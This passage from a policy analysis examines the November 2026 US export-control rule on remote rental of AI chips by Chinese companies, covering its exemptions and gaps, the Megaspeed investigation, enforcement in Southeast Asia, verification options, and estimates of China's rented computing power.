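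The operators have a good argument that the old controls did not cover these rentals. BIS had told the cloud industry since 2009 that computing capacity was outside its regulations. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned about training models for weapons or military intelligence. It would have been strange to limit the warning to those uses if every large rental to a Chinese company already needed a license. BIS also calls section 744.24 a "new control" and "a logical extension of existing controls", and there would be little to extend if the existing controls already covered these rentals.

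BIS guidance from earlier in 2026 could help either side. It reassured bona fide data-center operators that they could keep using, storing and servicing the advanced chips they had, as long as they otherwise complied with the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. An operator can cite this as evidence that BIS accepted its business. But export law generally forbids people to use or service an item they know was supplied illegally, so BIS may have offered the reassurance because it thought some chips had arrived without the required licenses.

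The operators' case seems stronger for an ordinary cloud company that bought chips to serve many customers and later rented some to a Chinese company. It is weaker where a Chinese company effectively arranged the purchase by choosing the hardware, promising to rent all of it for years and perhaps helping to finance it. Those chips are "for" the Chinese company in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it never owns them.

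The dispute also affects how much the new rule changes the law. If BIS is right about the past, some of the rentals were already illegal, and the rule clarifies a prohibition that BIS had not enforced. If the operators are right, the rule closes a gap in the law.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS says it excluded them because they do not pose the same threat to national security.

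This exemption is valuable to Chinese companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese internet companies have customers all over the world, and their recommender systems run on large numbers of AI chips. An operator would not need a license under section 744.24 to supply ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP for choosing which videos to show TikTok users in Jakarta. Chatbots and video generators don't qualify, though they may be just as commercial and harmless.

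The exemption depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which the customer can change in an afternoon. If ByteDance switched a cluster of 2,000 H100s from recommending videos to training a language model, the exemption would end and the data center would need a license for the change of use. The operator may find it hard to tell when a customer has made such a switch.

The rule will also be hard to apply to clusters with mixed uses. A customer might use a cluster for recommendations during the evening peak and for training at night. Counting only the training chips would be reasonable if the customer kept them separate, but here it uses the same chips for both. A cautious operator would get a license for the whole cluster.

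### Licenses for five countries

Second, suppliers need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS chose the five because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

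This requirement applies regardless of the 12-million threshold or the customer's nationality. It covers a Malaysian company that wants 100 H100s for Malaysian hospitals, and a Malaysian dealer reselling those chips to another company in Kuala Lumpur.

Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt. An American cloud company can still send chips to its own data center in Johor without this license, as long as someone files the required reports. Stan writes that the American companies file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. That may be the American company if it ships the chips itself, but not if it orders them from a server maker in Taiwan.

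The exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24. If the American company rents more than 12 million TPP in Johor to a Shanghai developer, its supplier needs a license for that reason alone, and so does the company itself if it changes the use of chips it already has. The two requirements combine as follows:

| Transaction | Section 744.24 | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks | No license | License |
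| Malaysian operator buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Shanghai developer | License | License |
| American company ships 1,000 H100s to its Johor site to serve Malaysian banks | No license | Exempt, with reports |
| American company ships 1,000 H100s to its Johor site to rent to a Shanghai developer | License | Exempt, with reports |
| Japanese operator buys 15,000 B200s for Japan, to rent to Tencent | License | Doesn't apply to Japan |

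BIS justifies the five-country requirement as a measure against diversion, but it may affect rentals just as much. A Malaysian or Singaporean operator now needs a license to expand, so BIS can ask about its customers and could approve the license only if the operator promises not to serve any Chinese companies, even below the threshold. BIS has less leverage over American companies in the same countries, since they don't need this license.

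On paper, the November rule shortened the list of countries to which exports need a license. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement had stayed in the regulations, although BIS did not enforce it. BIS has now removed it, restored the older country-based requirements and added the five countries. Sellers shipping to Malaysia still need a license, but BIS now intends to enforce the requirement.

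BIS also threatens to penalize governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from their countries, extend license requirements to them or downgrade their status under US export controls. It may also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. None of these measures is automatic.

The rule also affects the factories that make and package chips. BIS already tells them to presume that certain advanced chips are data center AI chips, which need a license, unless there is good evidence otherwise. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country that faces a license requirement. Without this change, a Chinese company could more easily have a Singapore subsidiary design an AI chip, have a Taiwanese factory make it, and equip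 an offshore data center with its own chips.

### What the rule leaves alone

Rentals of up to 12 million TPP need no license under section 744.24. In the five listed countries, an operator without an American parent company still needs a license to buy the chips, but in Japan or most of Europe it may not need one.

The rule is less clear about buying access to a finished model. The license requirement depends on whether a company gets "direct or indirect access" to a large volume of computing power. An office in Shanghai that subscribes to a chatbot running in Singapore does use chips there, but it is buying answers and shares the hardware with other users. Ordinary subscriptions like this probably fall outside the rule. A Chinese company that reserved 1,000 H100s to run somebody else's model would have something much closer to a rental, and calling it a model subscription might not exempt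 it.

The rule covers a Chinese company that rents chips to run its own model for users abroad. If ByteDance uses 1,000 H100s in São Paulo to answer questions from Brazilians, the data center is providing the computing power to ByteDance. BIS says it intends to restrict "training or running" advanced models, so inference is not exempt.

The rule also doesn't stop model weights from going to China. Section 744.24 doesn't apply to the weights a training run produces, and BIS deleted the category for model weights that it had created in the AI Diffusion Rule. A developer that finished training in Malaysia on November 18 can take the weights home. A developer that trains below the threshold can do the same, as can one that trains above it with a license, unless the license conditions forbid it.

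The headquarters test also doesn't cover every company with Chinese ties. A start-up with Chinese founders and investors can rent as many chips as it likes if its headquarters and ultimate parent are really in Singapore. A careful operator should ask about its ownership, but that ownership alone doesn't make it a Chinese company under the test.

The largest omission is data centers in the United States. Despite the phrase "wherever located", section 744.24 only requires a license for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and a sale to a data center in Virginia is none of these. A shipment from a Taiwanese factory to Virginia isn't a reexport either, because a reexport is a shipment between two foreign countries, and an in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country. ByteDance could therefore rent 36,000 Blackwells in Virginia, 120 times the threshold, without anyone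 needing a license under section 744.24.

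## How far remote access can be policed

An operator in Johor now needs a license to switch 1,000 rented H100s from a Malaysian bank to a developer in Shanghai. The two rentals look alike from outside the building because the same servers draw about the same power. To tell them apart, BIS must find out who owns the chips, who the customer's ultimate parent is, how much capacity the customer uses across sites, and what it runs. Private companies in Asia hold most of this information, and some of them would lose a customer by sharing it.

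### What an investigator has to find out

The chips leave the best paper trail. Nvidia and the server makers know their direct buyers, importers file customs declarations, and BIS can ask an American supplier for its records. The records get worse further from the factory. An invoice shows who paid but may reveal little about where the chips went. Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), but that total includes some revenue from Taiwan and China. If the first buyer resells its servers inside Malaysia, US law still applies, but the only record may be a contract between two Malaysian companies.

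The customer's ultimate parent is harder to establish. Corporate registries list a company's directors and shareholders, and they are fairly reliable records of what the company filed. But a listed shareholder may be a holding company in a place that keeps owners' names private, or a person who holds the shares for someone else under a private agreement. In the case of the Chinese developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia, a registry search would have found a Malaysian business.

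An operator has better evidence than the registry because it knows who negotiated the contract, whose bank account the money comes from and where the customer's engineers log in from. BIS now expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which should include checking this kind of evidence. But a determined customer can make some of it misleading, and an operator that wants the business has little reason to investigate thoroughly.

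Operators also have good records of how many chips they have set aside for each customer, at least at their own sites, because they can't promise the same chips to somebody else. Bills are less useful, since they usually count hours and the threshold depends on how much computing power the customer has at once. A customer billed for 500,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month could have used 694 chips continuously, for about 11 million TPP, which is under the limit, or 2,000 chips for about ten and a half days, for nearly 32 million, which is over it. An investigator would need the operator's allocation records to know which.

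No operator can see what its customer rents elsewhere. A developer that rents from five operators appears as a modest customer in each one's books, and only the developer knows the total. If different subsidiaries or brokers sign the contracts, an investigator with all five sets of books may still not realize that the contracts belong to one customer. The investigator would also have to show that the data centers were linked before adding up their capacity.

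BIS has a much better chance of finding a cluster that could train a frontier model than one just over the legal threshold of 12 million, because the larger cluster uses far more electricity. A cluster just over the threshold needs 95 Nvidia servers with eight H100s each. Each server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the total is a little under one megawatt, which is easy to overlook in a region whose data centers use hundreds of megawatts. The 20,000 H200s on which Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 would draw about 25 megawatts, plus cooling. Few sites can supply that much to one customer, and the operator, its bank and the power company would all know about the contract.

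What the customer runs is the hardest thing to check. It matters mainly because of the exemption for recommender systems, and because BIS may license some uses and refuse others. An operator can see how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. A long training run tends to keep a whole cluster busy for weeks, while the load from a popular app rises and falls with its users' daily routines. But recommender systems also have to be trained, and from outside this can look like training a chatbot. If the customer uses confidential computing, the operator can't look inside the server to tell which it is. BIS would mostly have to rely on the customer's description.

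Even with all these facts, BIS may not be able to prove that the supplier broke the law. The license requirement depends on what the supplier knew or had reason to know at the time of the transaction. A supplier that ignored a Chinese customer's name in the contract would struggle to defend itself, but one that asked sensible questions and received convincing false answers has a good defense, even though the chips are already in Johor.

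### Megaspeed

Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing capacity. The investigation is the best-documented attempt to answer these questions about a real operator, and investigators have had far more access than they could expect in most cases.

Megaspeed came out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company that Megaspeed's founder controlled. That November, the British Virgin Islands company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by a Singaporean businessman. Megaspeed needed a license to buy H100s for Malaysia if its real parent was still a Chinese company, but not if the sales were genuine and complete, because it would then no longer have been a Chinese company under the headquarters test.

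Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, thought Nvidia should have been more suspicious of Megaspeed. He told The New York Times (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*) that the company raised "many red flags", including its ownership claims and possible ties to companies under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China.

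Thairath Online, citing customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, puts the purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion or more, for about 136,000 Nvidia chips. More than half were Blackwells. Even if all of them had been the less powerful H100s, their combined computing power would have been about 180 times the level at which the November 2026 rule starts to require a license.

US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which was already illegal. They also suspect it of keeping chips in Southeast Asia and letting Chinese companies use them over a network. Selling such remote access was generally lawful until November 2026, on the usual reading of the rules. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the second suspicion and notes that the new rule would restrict this access. Tom's Hardware, summarizing the New York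 Times investigation, mentions both possibilities and adds that nobody has published definitive proof.

Tom's Hardware reports that officials suspected diversion partly because they noticed a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of its disclosed data centers. This is a sensible check because so many chips need a lot of power. If they were all H100s in eight-chip servers, 136,000 of them would draw about 170 megawatts at full load, and Blackwells would draw more. If a company's known sites can supply only a fraction of that, officials have reason to ask where the other chips are. The answer may be innocent, since the chips could be in storage, in a building the company hasn't disclosed, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere in the region.

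The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline on November 17 in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Late that year, BIS inspected a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia, and its findings added to the suspicion, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

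The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. At its request, the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). As of November 11, 2026, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. It has announced an audit of its inventory to account for the restricted chips.

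BIS had customs data, the supplier's records, two inspections and an interview with the chief executive, but after two years the government had still not said publicly where the chips were or who had used them. Prosecutors may know much more than they have published. But a case this large would normally be among the easier ones to investigate, because few companies in the region import billions of dollars' worth of chips.

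The government acted without waiting for proof of diversion. On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and related companies to the Entity List, along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a company in Singapore. The rule covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). They now need a license for anything under US export jurisdiction, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not state that any had taken place.

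That low standard of proof makes the Entity List the most practical tool BIS has against a suspicious operator, but it can also make a listing unfair. Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites at second hand. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing. Listing is also slow. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was listed more than two years after the investigation began, and that this was the first addition to the list since October 2025. A listing cuts off new chips but doesn't remove those the company already has, and the people behind a listed company can start another.

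### Smuggling and lawful renting

Some of Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips resulted from failures of enforcement, though many arguments for the November rule treat all of it that way. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* reported that US officials suspected a Bangkok company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. Alibaba was allegedly one of several final customers. US prosecutors had described a scheme involving a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and a "rotating cast" of brokers. If the allegations are true, the shipments broke existing rules, and BIS could have stopped them without any new power over rentals.

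Under the reported contracts between ByteDance and Aolani and between INF Tech and Indosat, by contrast, the chips stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia. On the usual reading of US export controls, BIS had no law to enforce against those rentals.

The joint statement says that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. This is a substantial record against smuggling, though it doesn't show how many smugglers got away. It is hardly evidence of how well the government can police rentals. Prosecutors in a smuggling case can trace a shipment across a border, but in a rental case they would have to prove who was using a machine that hadn't moved.

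BIS began to map the rental business only in the summer of 2026. According to Stanciuc, the bureau's enforcement arm started a review a few days after the White House accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. The reviewers were listing countries with black markets that move chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office because it recorded legal conduct. It also suggests that the government lacked even a country-by-country record of remote use about three months before it issued the November rule.

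Stanciuc adds that the Commerce Department had earlier drafted a rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of diversion, but shelved it. US officials were therefore worried about these countries well before November 2026.

BIS is small for the job. In fiscal year 2024, it had a budget of $191 million and between 500 and 600 employees to handle licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of controlled export. At that time, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's reported imports alone were worth about 24 times the bureau's annual budget. The November rule adds unfamiliar work. BIS staff have to read each data center's application, check who owns its customers, decide whether its buildings are linked, and check later for changes. Even with twice the money, BIS could not do this for every operator and would have to concentrate on the largest.

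### What Malaysia and Singapore will enforce

US agents can't search a data center in Johor or Singapore on their own authority. They need the consent of the owner or the help of the local government, which has its own laws and its own reasons for wanting data centers.

Malaysia has moved some way toward the US position on smuggling. In March 2025 it was reportedly tracking Nvidia chips through the country under pressure from Washington (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*). Since July 14, 2025, it has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Its trade ministry later told the New York Times that it had strengthened its oversight of chip exports. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Malaysia opened an investigation in November 2026 into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary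 had imported AI hardware and then sent it abroad.

The permit rule applies when someone ships a server out of Johor, but not when a Shanghai company uses a server there over the internet, because only data leaves Malaysia. That is consistent with the trade ministry's hands-off position on data centers.

Singapore has treated the problem as fraud. In early 2025, prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. According to Fortune (2025), the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said Singapore did "not know for certain" whether they had stayed in Malaysia, and had asked Malaysia and the United States to help find out. In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. If each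 server held eight H100s, that would be about 7,300 chips, nearly ten times the new rule's threshold.

Fraud law is useful here because prosecutors have to prove that the buyer lied to the seller, not where the chips ended up. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed over suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to *What is Megaspeed* (Ng, 2026). But fraud law doesn't cover a buyer who tells the truth, such as an operator that told its supplier in 2025 that it planned to rent H100s to ByteDance.

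The November rule may make Singapore's approach more effective. American suppliers now have to ask operators about Chinese customers, and operators who want to hide those customers will be tempted to lie. Lying to a supplier to obtain servers might be fraud in Singapore, even though Singapore has no law against renting chips to Chinese companies. Singapore could then prosecute some evasion of the US rule under its own laws.

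Singapore's government seems comfortable with that distinction. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the day after the Megaspeed listing that Singapore was still investigating whether the company had broken Singapore's laws and was talking to US authorities, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore had earlier questioned Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis to prosecute her. Wong also said, as Bot Mutiny reports, "We do not want Singapore to be used and abused as a conduit" for evading US controls. He was promising to act against deception, not to check the ultimate parent of every cloud customer for BIS.

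Washington can press Malaysia and Singapore for more cooperation. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion, and both countries want to keep receiving chips. But a government that cooperates under threat may mostly conduct visible investigations, and Malaysia in particular would give up revenue from Chinese customers by cooperating.

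### The first weeks under the rule

The rule soon had a large effect on new shipments. Within about a week, Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Financial Times sources cited by TechSpot. Nvidia declined to comment. Nobody seemed to know whether the halt would last or was only a pause while companies worked out how to comply. TechSpot doesn't mention Brazil, the fifth country on the new list.

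The halt is good evidence that BIS can control the supply of new chips. It only has to influence a handful of companies, and they have too much to lose to ship before disputes over the rules are settled. But the halt doesn't show that anyone can identify Chinese customers. Sales to most buyers in these four countries now need a license whoever the customer is, so a supplier can comply by stopping them all, whether the buyer is a Malaysian hospital or an operator working for ByteDance.

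Financing has also become harder to get. Two sources told the Financial Times that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's planned ByteDance cluster. Lenders can help enforce the limits effectively because they examine a borrower's main contracts before lending, and a project that depends on a Chinese customer now carries an obvious legal risk. They will have less influence over an operator that has already paid for its servers.

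Existing providers complain that they don't know how to comply with the rule. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that companies had received "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the license. Operators have an interest in making the rule sound unworkable, but the complaint is plausible because BIS gave no advance notice and says that other parts of the government wrote the rule. If the application process stays unclear until February, some operators may drop their Chinese customers to be safe, while others may keep serving them and hope that BIS is too busy to notice.

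The research firm SemiAnalysis has tried to measure the rule's overall effect, and counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since it took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's findings from December 5. That is a lot for a rule little more than two weeks old, and it fits with the halt in shipments and Moonshot's decision to drop its $150 million Indonesian deal.

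The figure doesn't measure how much computing power China has lost. It combines delays with cancellations, and a contract that starts three months late has a very different effect from one that never starts. "Cloud business" is also measured in money, so a five-year contract for a small cluster can count for more than a one-year contract for a large one. The summary doesn't give the share of business that involved Chinese customers, and the shipping halt would also delay contracts with Malaysian or Japanese customers. It is also unclear where the Chinese customers went. If a developer canceled in Indonesia and rented the same number of chips in Virginia, the Indonesian contract would still count as canceled.

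Operators with existing Chinese customers can generally keep serving them until February 17, 2027, while seeking a license. So there is no reason to expect a sudden fall in the computing power that Chinese companies already rent. The early reports are about undelivered chips and contracts that haven't begun.

Outsiders will have trouble telling whether operators are complying once the deadline passes. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer today, and in March the chips are still busy but the developer is no longer on its customer list. A Malaysian company may have replaced the developer, or the developer may still be using the chips through an intermediary. If the developer is still listed, the operator may have a license or may be ignoring the rule, and US law generally keeps individual license applications confidential. Better evidence would be how many licenses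 BIS grants and refuses, whether it visits any data centers, and whether it punishes an operator for an unlicensed rental. A fall in the number of openly Chinese customers would be weaker evidence, because evasion would produce the same result.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running their models overseas. If they do, enforcement will get harder in one respect, because a company can spread inference over many small, inconspicuous clusters in different countries, each under the threshold.

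### Customer checks, usage reports and location verification

Three measures could give BIS some of the information it lacks. They work on different parts of the problem:

| What BIS needs to know | Customer checks | Usage reports | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Little help | The operator's claim | Yes, approximately |
| Who the ultimate parent is | Yes, if the documents are honest | Only the customer's name | No |
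| How much capacity the customer has | At one operator | Across all operators that report | No |
| What the customer runs | The customer's description | Some clues | No |

Customer checks resemble the rules for banks, which have to learn who is behind an account before they open it. An operator would ask for the names of a customer's owners, verify them, and do so again when the contract or the ownership changed. The November rule already pushes operators toward such checks. They should stop companies that are careless or only mildly dishonest, which may be most of them. They work less well on a customer that has good lawyers and a reason to hide its owners.

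The larger weakness is that the companies that check customers also profit from them. Nvidia had dealt with Megaspeed since 2023, but it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, the month after investigators asked for its records. The joint statement doesn't say that the request was the reason. Faisal reports that Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in November 2026, after the "no sell" decision. A small operator in Johor, with fewer lawyers and a greater need for the revenue, may be no more suspicious than Nvidia was.

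Usage reports would help BIS detect split contracts. If every operator reported each customer's chip count to BIS every month, BIS could add up a developer's capacity across companies and look for customers that repeatedly appeared just under the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed something similar in 2024 for large training runs on American clouds and their foreign resellers. Reporting would cost operators little because they already need these numbers to run their business.

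But the reports would repeat any mistakes in the customer checks. If two companies belong to the same Chinese parent and the operators don't know it, the reports will list them as two small customers. Operators outside the United States may also refuse to give their customer lists to a foreign government, or local law may forbid it. BIS could make reporting a condition of new chip licenses, which would cover operators that want to expand, but it would have less leverage over those that already have all the chips they need. BIS would also need staff to read the reports.

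Location verification addresses a different problem, that of establishing where a chip is. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times its reply, which carries a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than 500 kilometers away by cable. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in or near Johor. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

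Timing a chip's replies is an attractive way to check its location because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. But a slow reply may only mean a bad connection, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from another machine. An owner can also disconnect a chip from the internet, although BIS could treat long silence as a red flag. Chips already in use may need new software, which their owners would have to agree to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a location mechanism on advanced chips.

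Even if location verification worked perfectly, it could miss every unlicensed rental, because a rented chip is where it is supposed to be. An H100 in Johor reports the same correct location whether a bank in Kuala Lumpur or a developer in Shanghai is using it.

Regular location checks would still help in cases like Megaspeed's, where investigators had to consider smuggling and renting at the same time. Smugglers have taken chips out of servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware, so even a good inspection is reliable only for the day it takes place. Location checks would continue after the inspectors left. If daily checks had shown most of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, investigators could have largely set aside the theory that it was shipping them to China and spent the two years finding out who was using them.

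## How much computing power is at stake, and what could replace it

Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. In the spring of 2026, the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies. Aqib Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers for their figures for the piece, but none would share them. Estimates therefore rely on company filings, customs records, news reports and a good deal of guesswork.

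Zakaria measured computing power in H100-equivalents, the ratio of a chip's peak 8-bit speed to that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit can mislead because it leaves out memory and software. For example, Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory may make it better than an H100 for running a finished model.

### Four sources of chips

The ranges below are Zakaria's 90 percent ranges, except for rentals, where he doesn't state a confidence level.

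| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote rentals | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings reveal a lot about their sales to China. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted sales of the chip in April 2025, but those chips account for only 224,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the rest are H800s and A100s.

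Chinese chips total 904,000 H100-equivalents, of which Huawei made about 700,000. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips Chinese firms have sold, but it is less clear that the chips run as fast as their makers claim.

For rentals, Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and ran a simulation that drew randomly from these ranges. The biggest variable was a cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. The estimate includes data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, though Southeast Asia contributes most.

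King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to estimate upper and lower limits for the same number. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips that American frontier labs use. That left about 9 million for everyone else to rent, which is the upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from reported rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

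A companion ChinaTalk article started from demand, estimating how many chips China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until both had finished, which makes the agreement mildly reassuring, but the second analyst concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

There is a better check for the chips inside China. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks computing power, used customs records to estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there. Without rentals, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million, or 9 percent of King's 20 million. No similar check exists for rentals, because customs records show a rented chip as a Malaysian or American one.

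Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because signals sent abroad are delayed. This seems wrong, since the delay that matters for training is between chips in the same cluster.

### Smuggled chips and the 1.5 gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, which is higher than ChinaTalk's median. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's researchers blended two estimates. For the first, they collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to nearly 300,000. They scaled this up, assuming that authorities and reporters detect perhaps a quarter of all diversion, and reduced it to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of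 black-market dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

Supermicro servers, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, at about 111,000, make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. The Megaspeed figure comes from about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company in late 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. If that is right, the alleged total falls by about 40 percent. But Grunewald also cites a report that Megaspeed's Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies, so the total could just as well be too low.

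The highest figure in circulation comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had "ultimately ended up in China". The figure covers hardware physically in China, so it doesn't measure rentals in Malaysia. It also excludes the weaker models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

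The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt each. At 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. The same power would run fewer B200s, whose eight-chip servers draw about 14.3 kilowatts, but they would have the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s. If a fifth of the power goes to cooling and other equipment, the number of H100s it could run drops to about 940,000.

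SemiAnalysis gets the figure from a proprietary model of where every AI chip goes, so outsiders can't check it directly. In December the firm published some supporting trade data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan records shipping to China. Most of that gap has an innocent cause. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

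The prices are harder to explain without advanced AI chips. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is far too much for ordinary servers but about right for ones with eight of these chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents if all the chips were B200s. Licensed H200s could account for only a small part of this trade.

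That is close to Epoch's median of 480,000 for all of 2025, which was three times the figure for 2024. This helps reconcile the two sets of numbers, because Epoch stopped counting at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis published its figure of 1.5 gigawatts in November 2026. Adding 500,000 to Epoch's 660,000 gives nearly 1.2 million.

### What China would lose without rentals

By ChinaTalk's median estimates, Chinese companies would lose 36 percent of their computing power if every rental abroad ended. Zakaria's range for rentals puts the loss between 25 and 50 percent, with other sources of computing power held at their medians. King's rental figure of 670,000 would make it 27 percent. The more smuggled chips China has, the less it depends on rented ones, so 1.2 million smuggled chips would lower the 36 percent loss to 29 percent.

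King writes that ChinaTalk's estimate implies an increase of at least 80 percent in China's computing power, but ChinaTalk's medians give 56 percent. King's baseline appears to leave out smuggled chips.

The November 2026 rule can't take away all of this rented computing power. It doesn't cover rentals in the United States, rentals below 12 million TPP or recommender systems, and BIS may license some of the rest. Nobody has published a breakdown of the rented chips by country. If a third of them were in the United States, China would lose 24 percent of its computing power if all the other rentals ended. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, so some of the business might have shrunk without the rule.

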